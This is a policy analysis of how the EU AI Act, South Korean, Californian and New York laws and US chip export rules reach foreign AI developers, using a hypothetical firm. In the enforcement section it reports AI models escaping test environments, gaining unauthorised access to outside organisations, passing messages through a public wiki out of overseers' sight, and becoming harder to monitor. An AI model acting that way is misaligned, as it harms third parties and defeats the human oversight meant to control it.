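# Applying National AI Safety Rules to Foreign and Offshore Developers

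## What a national AI safety rule can and cannot reach

A safety floor is the minimum safety work that the law requires of every covered AI developer. The European Union and several American states have enacted floors for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Each of these governments has firm control over people, property and business inside its borders, but AI models come from several countries and reach users almost anywhere. A foreign developer, meaning one established outside the country that made the rule, may compete with domestic developers for the same customers without doing the same safety work. Offshore developers are foreign developers that chose their location at least partly to avoid a rule.

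### The floor and the foreign rival

Current minimum requirements are fairly modest. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks up to June 2026 and found four developer duties in all of them: writing a safety and security protocol, assessing the model's risks, taking measures to reduce them, and publishing the protocol, often with redactions. Many also require developers to report serious incidents, within 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act. Legislators in New York and California included mandatory outside evaluation in their drafts but later removed it, while Illinois kept it. The EU AI Act covers more models and a wider set of harms than any of the state laws.

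Stricter minimum requirements are under discussion. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed American legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a controlled pace for the most advanced models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects an outright pause, partly on the ground that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Speed limits would delay a developer, which a foreign rival could exploit more easily than the staffing and paperwork that most present duties require.

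Suppose a minimum safety standard adds two months of testing to every new model. If every company selling in the country must do the testing, customers wait longer but the companies keep roughly the same competitive positions, though a fixed cost burdens small firms more than large ones. If foreign companies can skip the testing, domestic ones release two months later, some customers move to the untested models, and the country gets less safety from the same rule. Some developers may also relocate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this "regulatory arbitrage" among the problems that countries find harder to solve without coordination. The share of activity that reappears under weaker rules is usually called leakage. The report also points out that an AI system may do harm outside the country where it was built, so even a country with no AI industry to protect has a reason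 to care what foreign developers do.

Much of the opposition to floors comes from worry about foreign rivals. David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", warned in June 2026 that the United States could lose its lead over China through overregulation, and he put that lead at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) sets out this reasoning in order to dispute it. The argument is that every dollar spent on assessments and approvals is taken from development, that a review lasting months leaves a model obsolete because capabilities double every six months, and that Chinese competitors meanwhile deploy without constraint.

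The last step of the argument looks too strong. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes China's national AI standards as mandatory and as a broad layer of compliance requirements for firms there. Chinese developers therefore face minimum requirements too, though different ones, and the effect on competition depends on the difference in cost between the two sets. Other countries have less in place. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a Chinese-led assessment of 24 countries, found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for measures such as controlling deployment and reporting incidents. A developer looking for light rules would probably have some choice of where to go.

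### Making a rule and enforcing it

International law distinguishes a country's power to make a rule (prescriptive jurisdiction) from its power to enforce it (enforcement jurisdiction). The power to decide cases in court is a third category. A law has extraterritorial reach when it applies to persons or conduct outside the country's territory.

The 1927 *Lotus* judgment still supplies the basic rules on applying national law abroad, as Kamminga (2020) explains in *Extraterritoriality*. The Permanent Court of International Justice had to decide whether Turkey could try a French national after a French ship struck a Turkish one outside any country's waters, killing Turkish nationals. A state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless international law permits it. Making laws about conduct abroad is easier to justify. The court's wording left states wide discretion to do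 this, but Kamminga finds that later state practice does not support such a broad reading, and that a state needs a sufficient connection to what it regulates.

Three grounds of jurisdiction supply that connection in most AI cases.

- **Territory.** A state may regulate what happens on its soil, whoever does it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, notes that a data centre is often subject to the jurisdiction of the country where it stands. A floor could on this ground cover a foreign company that trains a model there.
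- **Nationality.** A state may regulate its own citizens and companies when they act abroad. The same review calls data-centre operators jurisdictional "hooks": if an American company runs a data centre in another country, Washington has a legal hold on the operator even though the building is out of its reach.
- **Effects.** A state may regulate foreign conduct that has, in the words of an American legal restatement reprinted in H2O's *Chua Han Mow v. United States*, "a substantial effect within its territory". The EU AI Act extends to developers in other countries where they intend the output of their systems for use in the Union, as *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) shows from the Act's recitals.

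*AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) gives an example of how far jurisdiction based on effects can reach. If a European company hires a recruitment contractor outside the EU, the AI system the contractor uses to sort candidates must comply with the Act. The paper acknowledges that it may be hard to tell whether a result came from an AI system or a person. The contractor could put a person between the system and the final decision and argue that the output is no longer the system's.

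Kamminga warns that a law is not automatically lawful because it fits one of these grounds. States also disagree on exactly what the effects principle contains. Governments sometimes resist laws that reach beyond another state's borders. In 1996 the United States passed a law to penalise foreign firms that dealt in property expropriated by Cuba. Other governments protested and adopted "blocking statutes", which forbid companies to comply with a foreign law, and the United States eventually suspended enforcement. Courts sometimes narrow a law's reach. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that Europe's "right to be forgotten" did not oblige search engines outside the EU to remove links.

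The law on enforcement is much less disputed. A state may not enforce its rules on another state's territory without that state's consent. Even if the EU AI Act clearly covers a company in Shenzhen, an AI inspector from Brussels cannot enter its office and demand test records. A government can act at home by closing its market, fining a local subsidiary, seizing local assets, or ordering its own companies to stop supplying the developer. Its practical power over a foreign developer therefore depends on what that developer has or needs inside the country.

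### Three types of outside developer

That suggests sorting foreign developers by their exposure to the regulating country. **Sellers** offer their models to users there. **Compute-dependent developers** do not sell there but rely on chips or cloud computing that the country controls. **Detached developers** do neither. These labels depend on which country is regulating, so a company can be a seller in Europe and detached from China. Many sellers also depend on the country's chips, and they count as sellers because the government can use both kinds of pressure on them.

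Lindgate is a hypothetical developer headquartered in a country with no minimum safety standards. A second country has such standards and a regulator.

Lindgate begins as a seller, with paying customers, a sales office, a bank account and a local reseller in the regulating country. The law can cover it without much difficulty. California's S.B. 942, for instance, applies to AI systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly users, and *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that California's AI laws apply based on where the user is, regardless of where the company is registered. If Lindgate ignores the floor, the regulator can fine the sales office, go after the money in the account and forbid the reseller to offer the model, all without sending officials abroad. The effect of these measures depends on how much Lindgate earns in the country.

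After a year Lindgate decides that these customers are worth less than the safety work would cost. It closes the office and blocks local users, but keeps training its models on servers rented from a cloud company based in the regulating country. The government now has no local office or sales from which to collect fines. It still has power over the cloud company, and can order it to ask for evidence of safety work before renting out servers. It can also put an export licence condition on advanced chips, which is a promise or limit that an exporter or buyer must accept to receive controlled goods. The pressure on Lindgate is indirect and depends on a supplier's diligence. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* cautions that a government which claims jurisdiction over a data centre does not necessarily control the equipment or data inside.

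Lindgate then moves its training to a data centre in its home country, with chips from a third country, and releases its newest model as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Lindgate is now detached from the regulator. The law may still cover it on paper, because people in the regulator's country use the model and feel its effects, but the regulator can no longer make Lindgate do anything. It can regulate local businesses that host the model or build products on it, and it can ask Lindgate's home government for help. Private users are harder to deal with. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of governing AI models while they are in use, and treats open-weight models outside the big commercial services as a case where controls that work through a platform are less effective.

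### Who the outsiders are, and how far behind

Most of the leading AI developers are based outside the European Union. The closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's own service or its partners, come mainly from American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The best-known open-weight families are largely Chinese. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM, alongside Meta's models from the United States. France's Mistral is the main European developer in the paper's timeline of important open releases.

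American companies are based in the United States, so Washington's concern is mostly with Chinese ones. Amodei has claimed that tighter restrictions would slow China's progress enough to widen the American lead significantly over three to five years. That forecast only makes sense if Chinese developers are mostly compute-dependent. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), published by the Chinese state-linked newspaper Global Times, quotes a technology commentator who calls the proposals hostile and groundless. For Beijing, the foreign developers are the American laboratories. Any that offers no service in China and uses no Chinese chips is detached, and China has very little leverage to enforce its rules against it.

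The gap between open-weight and closed models affects how much a country risks by regulating its own firms first. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this gap in days by taking an open-weight model's score on a common index and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368, and its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

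A single measurement of the lag depends on when in the release cycle it is taken. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag then grew daily. Averages are steadier: Epoch AI, a research group, puts the mean lag since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The lag in cybersecurity is longer, at six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. That may be the more relevant number for a safety floor, since all the American bills in the CSIS comparison cover cyberattacks. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the real lag longer than any of these figures.

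Even so, three or four months is short compared with the time serious safety work could take. A floor that delayed every American release by one month would use up about a third of a 93-day lead. The loss would happen once if each model were a separate project, but it could grow if each model helps build the next. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes models helping to build their successors as already starting across the industry. A floor that required only a published protocol would use up almost none of the lead.

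### Four positions

People who accept most of these facts still disagree about what a country should do.

- **Conditions on market access.** A country should let foreign developers offer models to its users only if they meet its floor, and *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that a rule with wide territorial scope is more likely to become a company's policy worldwide.
- **Conditions on chips and cloud computing.** A country that controls scarce computing power should supply it only to developers that do the safety work, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests for the latest generation of AI chips.
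- **Recognition.** A country should accept compliance with a foreign regime that achieves the same result, so that developers do not have to prove the same thing to every government.
- **Restraint.** A country should leave developers abroad to their own governments, because it cannot enforce its rules on those most determined to avoid them, and the attempt burdens cooperative firms and provokes retaliation.

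## The case for making market access depend on safety

A car maker that wants to sell in Germany has to meet European safety rules, whether it builds its cars in Bavaria or Korea. Supporters of market-access conditions would treat AI models the same way. A country's conditions would apply only to models offered to its own customers, not to those a laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou builds for the rest of the world. A laboratory that disliked the conditions could choose not to sell there.

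Making market access depend on safety addresses much of the worry about foreign rivals, since every seller in the market must do the same testing. It also removes an incentive to relocate. Safety requirements tied to where a model is trained give a company a reason to train elsewhere, but requirements tied to where it is sold apply wherever the company trains. If Mistral moved its headquarters and all its servers from France to Dubai, it would have the same duties for every model it continued to offer in Europe.

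A country can also set conditions on access to its own market without other countries' agreement, just as a port can inspect a foreign ship without asking the country where it is registered. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the EU is seeking a global pact on AI but has so far failed to win over President Trump. The EU can set conditions on its own market without such a pact.

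The argument is weaker outside the home market. Mistral and an American company also compete for customers in Brazil, where the American company could offer a model that hasn't been through the European testing. The "Brussels effect" depends on whether the company would find it worthwhile to make such a model.

### How one market's rule spreads

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way companies follow EU rules in countries where they don't have to. Bradford lists five conditions for this to happen. The market must be large, and its regulator must be able to write and enforce rules. The rules must be strict and apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. Finally, the company must find it hard or expensive to split its product or its production by market.

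Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the idea to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They distinguished a *de facto* effect, in which companies change their products abroad, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments copy the law. Writing in 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal, they tentatively expected parts of it to have both effects. Their firmest predictions were about products that the Act calls "high-risk", such as medical devices and some software for managing workers, which they estimated at 5–15% of the EU's AI market. The proposal had no specific duties for the large models on which such products are built. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that developers might still build those models to suit EU rules, so that customers' products would comply by default, and that legislators might add duties later, which they did.

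The *de facto* effect depends on two decisions. Suppose that Lindgate, the hypothetical developer, earns €150 million a year in profit from European customers and that compliance would cost it €40 million. It stays in Europe because the profit exceeds the cost. It then has to decide whether to sell the compliant version everywhere else or maintain a separate, non-compliant one, which would cost perhaps €30 million a year in extra engineering, testing and support. If selling the compliant version worldwide loses Lindgate less business than that, it has no reason to keep two versions.

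The size of its market gives the EU leverage, at least over the American companies. The EU has about 450 million people, many of them in rich countries, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell there. A Chinese laboratory that gives its models away and earns little in Europe has much less to lose from being shut out. The EU's rules are also stricter than most others on some points. For example, its toughest duties start at a tenth of the computing power that triggers the Californian and New York laws.

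Demand will probably remain strong too, as long as the duties are mostly testing and paperwork. A bank that has built its customer service on an American model is very unlikely to drop it because the developer spent more on evaluation, but it might well object if the model arrived months late or refused many more requests. Regulatory capacity is the most doubtful condition, and the EU's first months of enforcement provide direct evidence about it.

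The cost of splitting the product by market varies considerably from duty to duty. A developer tests a model's ability to help with a cyberattack once, and the result applies in every market. Protecting the model's parameters against theft likewise protects them for every customer. Training data is even harder to divide. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* uses the phrase "early forking" for a change so early in development that the company must maintain two lines of technology from then on. A second training run for Europe alone would be an expensive example. Labels, content filters, individual features and release dates are easy to vary by country, and developers have already held some products back from the EU.

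The Brussels effect should be fairly strong for evaluation and security but weak for release timing. An American company might do all the European safety work and still release the model at home first. That work would give Brazilian users some benefit, but less than a rule requiring the company to finish testing before any release.

Evidence that this has happened with AI models is hard to find. Anthropic and OpenAI both published safety frameworks in 2023, before the EU adopted the Act, so the EU did not necessarily cause them to test models worldwide today.

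### The EU AI Act for a provider outside Europe

The Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. Under the Act, a model's provider is the company that develops it and offers it under its own name. Lindgate, which is headquartered outside the EU but has customers there, would take the following steps.

Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established. This means supplying the model there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines count access through a programming interface, a download or an app as placing a model on the market, so Lindgate's free chatbot would qualify. If Lindgate clearly excluded the EU in its terms and a Dutch company built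 the model into a European product anyway, the guidelines would treat the Dutch company as the model's provider.

Article 2(1)(c), a separate and wider rule, covers providers and users of AI *systems* outside the EU when people use the system's output in the EU, as with the recruitment contractor who sorts candidates for a European firm. An AI system is the working product, such as a model together with its interface and instructions. The rule does not mention general-purpose models, so Lindgate would not owe the duties on models merely because someone in Madrid used a report that its model wrote in Toronto.

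The output rule also has limited practical effect for now. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, notes that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. National authorities will do much of the enforcement, but by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, although the deadline was August 2025.

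The Act reserves its strictest duties for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. A common way to estimate that number is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, comes to 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^25, just over the threshold. Lindgate would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, and could argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

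Article 53 of the EU AI Act covers every general-purpose model. It requires technical documentation for the authorities, information for companies that build on the model, a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and a public summary of the training data. The Act's recitals say that the copyright duty applies wherever the training took place, so that no provider gains an advantage in the EU by training under weaker copyright rules elsewhere. The case for making market access depend on safety applies the same reasoning to safety rules. Open-weight models are exempt from part of Article 53 if their licence is free and open and they pose no systemic risk.

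Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and secure the model and the physical infrastructure that holds it. The Commission's announcement, as reproduced in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, gives examples of these risks: cyberattacks, manipulation that harms people, models that escape human control, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

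The security duty applies well beyond European territory. If Lindgate keeps its model's parameters in a data centre in Virginia, it has to protect that building to a standard that Europeans set. Although the EU has no power to send officers there, it can make the sale in Europe depend on the data centre's security.

Article 54 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative before it places its model on the EU market. The representative is a person or firm in the EU with a written mandate to answer to the regulator. It must check that the documentation exists and that the provider has met its duties under Articles 53 and 55, and it must keep the documents for ten years. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must give up the mandate and immediately tell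 the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, why.

That last duty is quite clever because it turns a private firm with access to Lindgate's papers into a source of warnings. How well it works will depend on how closely representatives examine those papers, and Lindgate chooses and pays its own representative. The representative also gives the AI Office a contact in Europe, but the Act's fines fall on the provider, whose money may be outside Europe.

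Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission can ask Lindgate for documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether Lindgate complies, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access through a programming interface or to the source code. It can then tell Lindgate to meet its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that a structured dialogue usually comes before such an order, and that the Commission can make a provider's commitments in that dialogue binding.

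Lindgate can sell a model in the EU without first getting a licence or approval from the AI Office. The EU accepts the provider's own assurance and relies on its power to question the provider and to bar the model from the market later.

### What a fine would cost

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose Lindgate had a turnover of €4 billion last year, €600 million of it from Europe.

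- 3% of €4 billion is €120 million. This is more than €15 million, so the maximum is €120 million.
- That equals 20% of Lindgate's European sales and 80% of its €150 million European profit.
- For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be only €6 million, so the €15 million figure applies instead. It equals 7.5% of turnover.
- The two limits meet at a turnover of €500 million.

Basing the maximum fine on worldwide turnover matters most for companies with few European customers. A developer with the same €4 billion turnover but only €80 million of European sales would face a maximum fine of one and a half times those sales. Staying in the European market and ignoring the rules would be reckless, but the developer would also have less reason to stay at all.

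Ignoring the duties saves Lindgate €40 million a year, so whether the fine deters it depends on how likely the fine is. If the Commission always imposed the maximum, breaking the law would cost more than it saved once the yearly chance of a fine passed one in three. But the Commission has to consider the gravity and length of the breach, so a real fine could be well below the maximum. A €40 million fine would only cancel the saving if Lindgate were certain to pay it every year. Withdrawal is the heavier threat because it would cost Lindgate the whole €150 million for as long as the ban lasted. Both threats work only if the regulator can find out what happened.

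Companies can be fined for failing to cooperate with the regulator as well as for breaking the Act's safety duties. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that refusing a request for information is enough, and KIberblick adds wrong, incomplete or misleading answers and a refusal to give access to the model. This helps a regulator that cannot visit the laboratory, because it can punish a company for refusing access without proving that the model was dangerous.

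### The enforcement record since August 2026

The Commission could not use any of these powers on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit then had 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives 40 as the number working on AI safety, which may be a slightly broader count of much the same group. Either number is small compared with the staff of the companies the unit supervises. The Act makes providers do most of the testing, and the Commission can hire outside experts, so the unit does not need as many staff as a laboratory, but it does need enough to recognise a bad answer from a provider. Evaluation methods are also still in development. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office asked experts how to conduct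 "embedded" evaluations of systemic-risk models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* supports this date. It reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The date of 29 August given in some accounts must therefore be wrong.

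One set of requests covered safety and security: how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Mätzler confirms that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. The other set covered copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published the summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions.

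Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but she declined to name them. The Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. In October she described the recipients as providers of the most advanced models "around the world", but outside observers cannot tell whether the Commission wrote to any Chinese laboratory or whether one replied.

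The Commission's contacts with OpenAI and Anthropic are better documented. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. In September OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, and the Commission said it had received an incident report. KIberblick cites reporting that OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before confirming it publicly. A Commission spokesman would not say when the report arrived, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met its duty to report without undue delay.

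The same spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". Formal requests to the two companies followed in October, as Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on the 9th. The same day, the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel about loss-of-control incidents (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). By November, according to Uuk's newsletter, the Commission was asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It was also asking about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

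Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, as of 6 December, Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January. The Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Four months into enforcement, it had obtained documents and incident reports from the two American companies, but had not opened a formal case against either, issued a fine or ordered the withdrawal of a model.

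Tying the rules to the market would create a legal difficulty for any case. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told Euronews that this exemption covers the escapes. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around it by treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment. The exemption may also apply to some models and not others. One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was OpenAI's flagship, Sol, and if Europeans could already use Sol at the time, OpenAI would find it harder to call the episode pre-market research. It would be even more difficult to bring a case over a model that a company only ever uses internally.

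Some supporters of the Act want the Commission to go further. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell ask EU leaders to use the full range of measures, up to fines and removal from the market. They also observe that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. This diagnosis seems right. OpenAI and Anthropic are also the easy cases, because they have European customers to lose and publish a good deal about their own failures. Overseeing a seller that disclosed nothing would be far more work for 36 people.

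### South Korea, California and New York

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, which is broader on paper than the EU's rule for models. A foreign company with no office in Korea must appoint a local representative if it passes any one of three thresholds in the final decree:

- total revenue of 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in the previous year
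- revenue of 10 billion won (roughly $7 million) from AI services in the previous year
- an average of one million Korean users a day over the last three months of that year

Small foreign firms that fall below Korea's thresholds don't have to pay for a representative. The EU, by contrast, requires one from any non-EU provider unless its model qualifies for the open-source exemption. Korea's safety duties for the largest models start at 10^26 operations of training compute.

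The penalties are very light. The highest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. It applies to a company that fails to tell users they are dealing with AI, fails to appoint a representative, or disobeys an order to stop or correct a violation. For a company at the trillion-won threshold, that is 0.003% of revenue, a thousandth of the EU's 3%. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. A large developer may well comply for the sake of its reputation or its relations with the Korean government, but hardly because of the fine.

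California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, contains no territorial clause. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The definition covers companies in Paris or Beijing as well as San Francisco. The US Constitution limits the law's reach by requiring a sufficient connection between the company and the state before a court can hear a case, but offering the model to Californians would usually help establish that connection.

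American law is fairly permissive about conditions of this type. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, although nearly all the farms were in other states. The court accepted that a state can make sales depend on how a producer behaves elsewhere. The case concerned trade between states, however, and a dispute over a foreign AI developer could raise other questions, such as interference with federal foreign policy.

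New York's RAISE Act explicitly covers frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates "in whole or in part" in the state, so it applies to a foreign developer that trains abroad and serves New Yorkers over the internet. As amended in 2026, the law closely follows SB 53's thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | When it covers a developer based elsewhere | Training compute for the strictest duties | Highest fine |
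|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | It places a general-purpose model on the EU market | 10^25 operations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Its conduct affects the Korean market or users | 10^26 operations | 30 million won |
| California's SB 53 | No territorial clause; constitutional limits apply | 10^26 operations, and revenue above $500 million for most duties | $1 million per violation |
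| New York's RAISE Act | It develops, deploys or operates a frontier model at least partly in the state | 10^26 operations, and revenue above $500 million for most duties | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 does not require a local representative or let officials withdraw a model. A $1 million fine would matter little to a company of Lindgate's size, though its lawyers might worry more about a public finding that it had broken its own published safety protocol. Of the four laws, only the EU's combines fines that scale with the company's size and an explicit power to take a general-purpose model off the market.

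## The case for attaching safety conditions to chips and cloud computing

Conditions on market access stop working when a developer gives up the market. Lindgate stopped selling in the regulator's country but still rented its chips from a cloud company there. Supporters of conditions on computing power would use that dependence by having chip makers and cloud companies supply a developer only if it does the required safety work, wherever it is based and whoever its customers are.

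Safety conditions on chips and cloud computing would also deal with competition in other countries, where market-access rules are weak. A condition on chips applies to the training itself, and so to every copy of the model in every market. A developer that skipped the tests could not make up for it by selling elsewhere, because it would have trouble training its next model.

Another advantage is that a government can attach a condition to chips before training starts, whereas the EU's duties on models begin only when a model goes on the market. The condition could then cover models that a company uses only internally, as well as open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

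Computing power is easier to police than the other things a developer needs. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons: outsiders can detect large clusters of chips, suppliers can refuse a buyer, officials can count chips, and only a few companies make them. Data and algorithms are much harder to control because people can copy them very easily.

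The United States has the most extensive law on who may obtain advanced chips. It already attaches detailed conditions to the chips, though so far for purposes other than safety testing.

### How American export law follows a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, administers the country's export rules for chips, which continue to apply after a chip has left the United States. If an American company ships a server from Texas to a data centre in Malaysia, that is an *export*. If the Malaysian owner then sells the server to a company in Thailand, the sale is a *reexport*, and if the Thai company passes it to another firm in Bangkok, that is an *in-country transfer*. The Bureau can require a licence for each step, even though no American takes part in the last two.

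An applicant for a licence has to say what the goods are, who will receive them and what they are for. The Bureau usually consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and it can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions, such as limits on who may use the chips or a requirement to report regularly. A company that breaks a condition can lose the licence and face a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction. Deliberate violations can lead to prison. The Bureau can also cut a foreign company off from American goods altogether, which is often the more serious threat to a company with no assets in the United States.

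Most advanced AI chips are made outside America. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. The *foreign direct product rule* extends American law to certain products made abroad if they are the direct product of particular American technology or software, or if they come from a factory whose essential equipment is itself such a product. TSMC relies on American chip-making machines and design software, so a chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia can need an American licence even if it never passes through the United States.

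The foreign-produced direct product rule has several versions, each with its own lists of products and of destinations or recipients. The Bureau of Industry and Security added more versions in December 2024 through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. The version for advanced computing chips now applies to destinations worldwide, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule claims jurisdiction based on where technology came from, which is a less familiar basis than territory or nationality, and critics object to this claim.

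For a long time the export rules covered the movement of chips but not their rental, which left a large gap. The Bureau concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese laboratory that could not import a chip could therefore lawfully rent the same chip in a Malaysian data centre. In June 2026, during a dispute over an order restricting Anthropic's models, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) cited a bill in Congress that would give the Bureau explicit power over remote access as a sign that the Bureau did not yet have that power.

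### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security has since narrowed the gap without waiting for Congress. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments. The Bureau left part of its old position on cloud computing in place and attached the new duty to the chips. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to certain companies.

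The rule covers companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, a group that includes mainland China and Hong Kong. It also covers subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, so a Chinese laboratory cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. The Bureau will decide licence applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security.

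A "large amount" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's published figures can be used to convert this threshold into a number of chips.

- An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. 989 × 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800.
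- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 is about 760, so a customer reaches the threshold with roughly 760 H100s.
- The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, which brings the number down to roughly 330.

This is a small cluster by the standards of the leading laboratories. At 40% of their maximum speed, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. They would need a little over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and more than ten years to reach the 10^26 in the California and New York laws. A low threshold makes sense for the Bureau because it wants to limit the use of AI models as well as their training. A safety regulator would probably want a different measure, because TPP describes how fast a group of chips can work, while safety laws count the total operations in a training run, which also depend on how long the run lasts.

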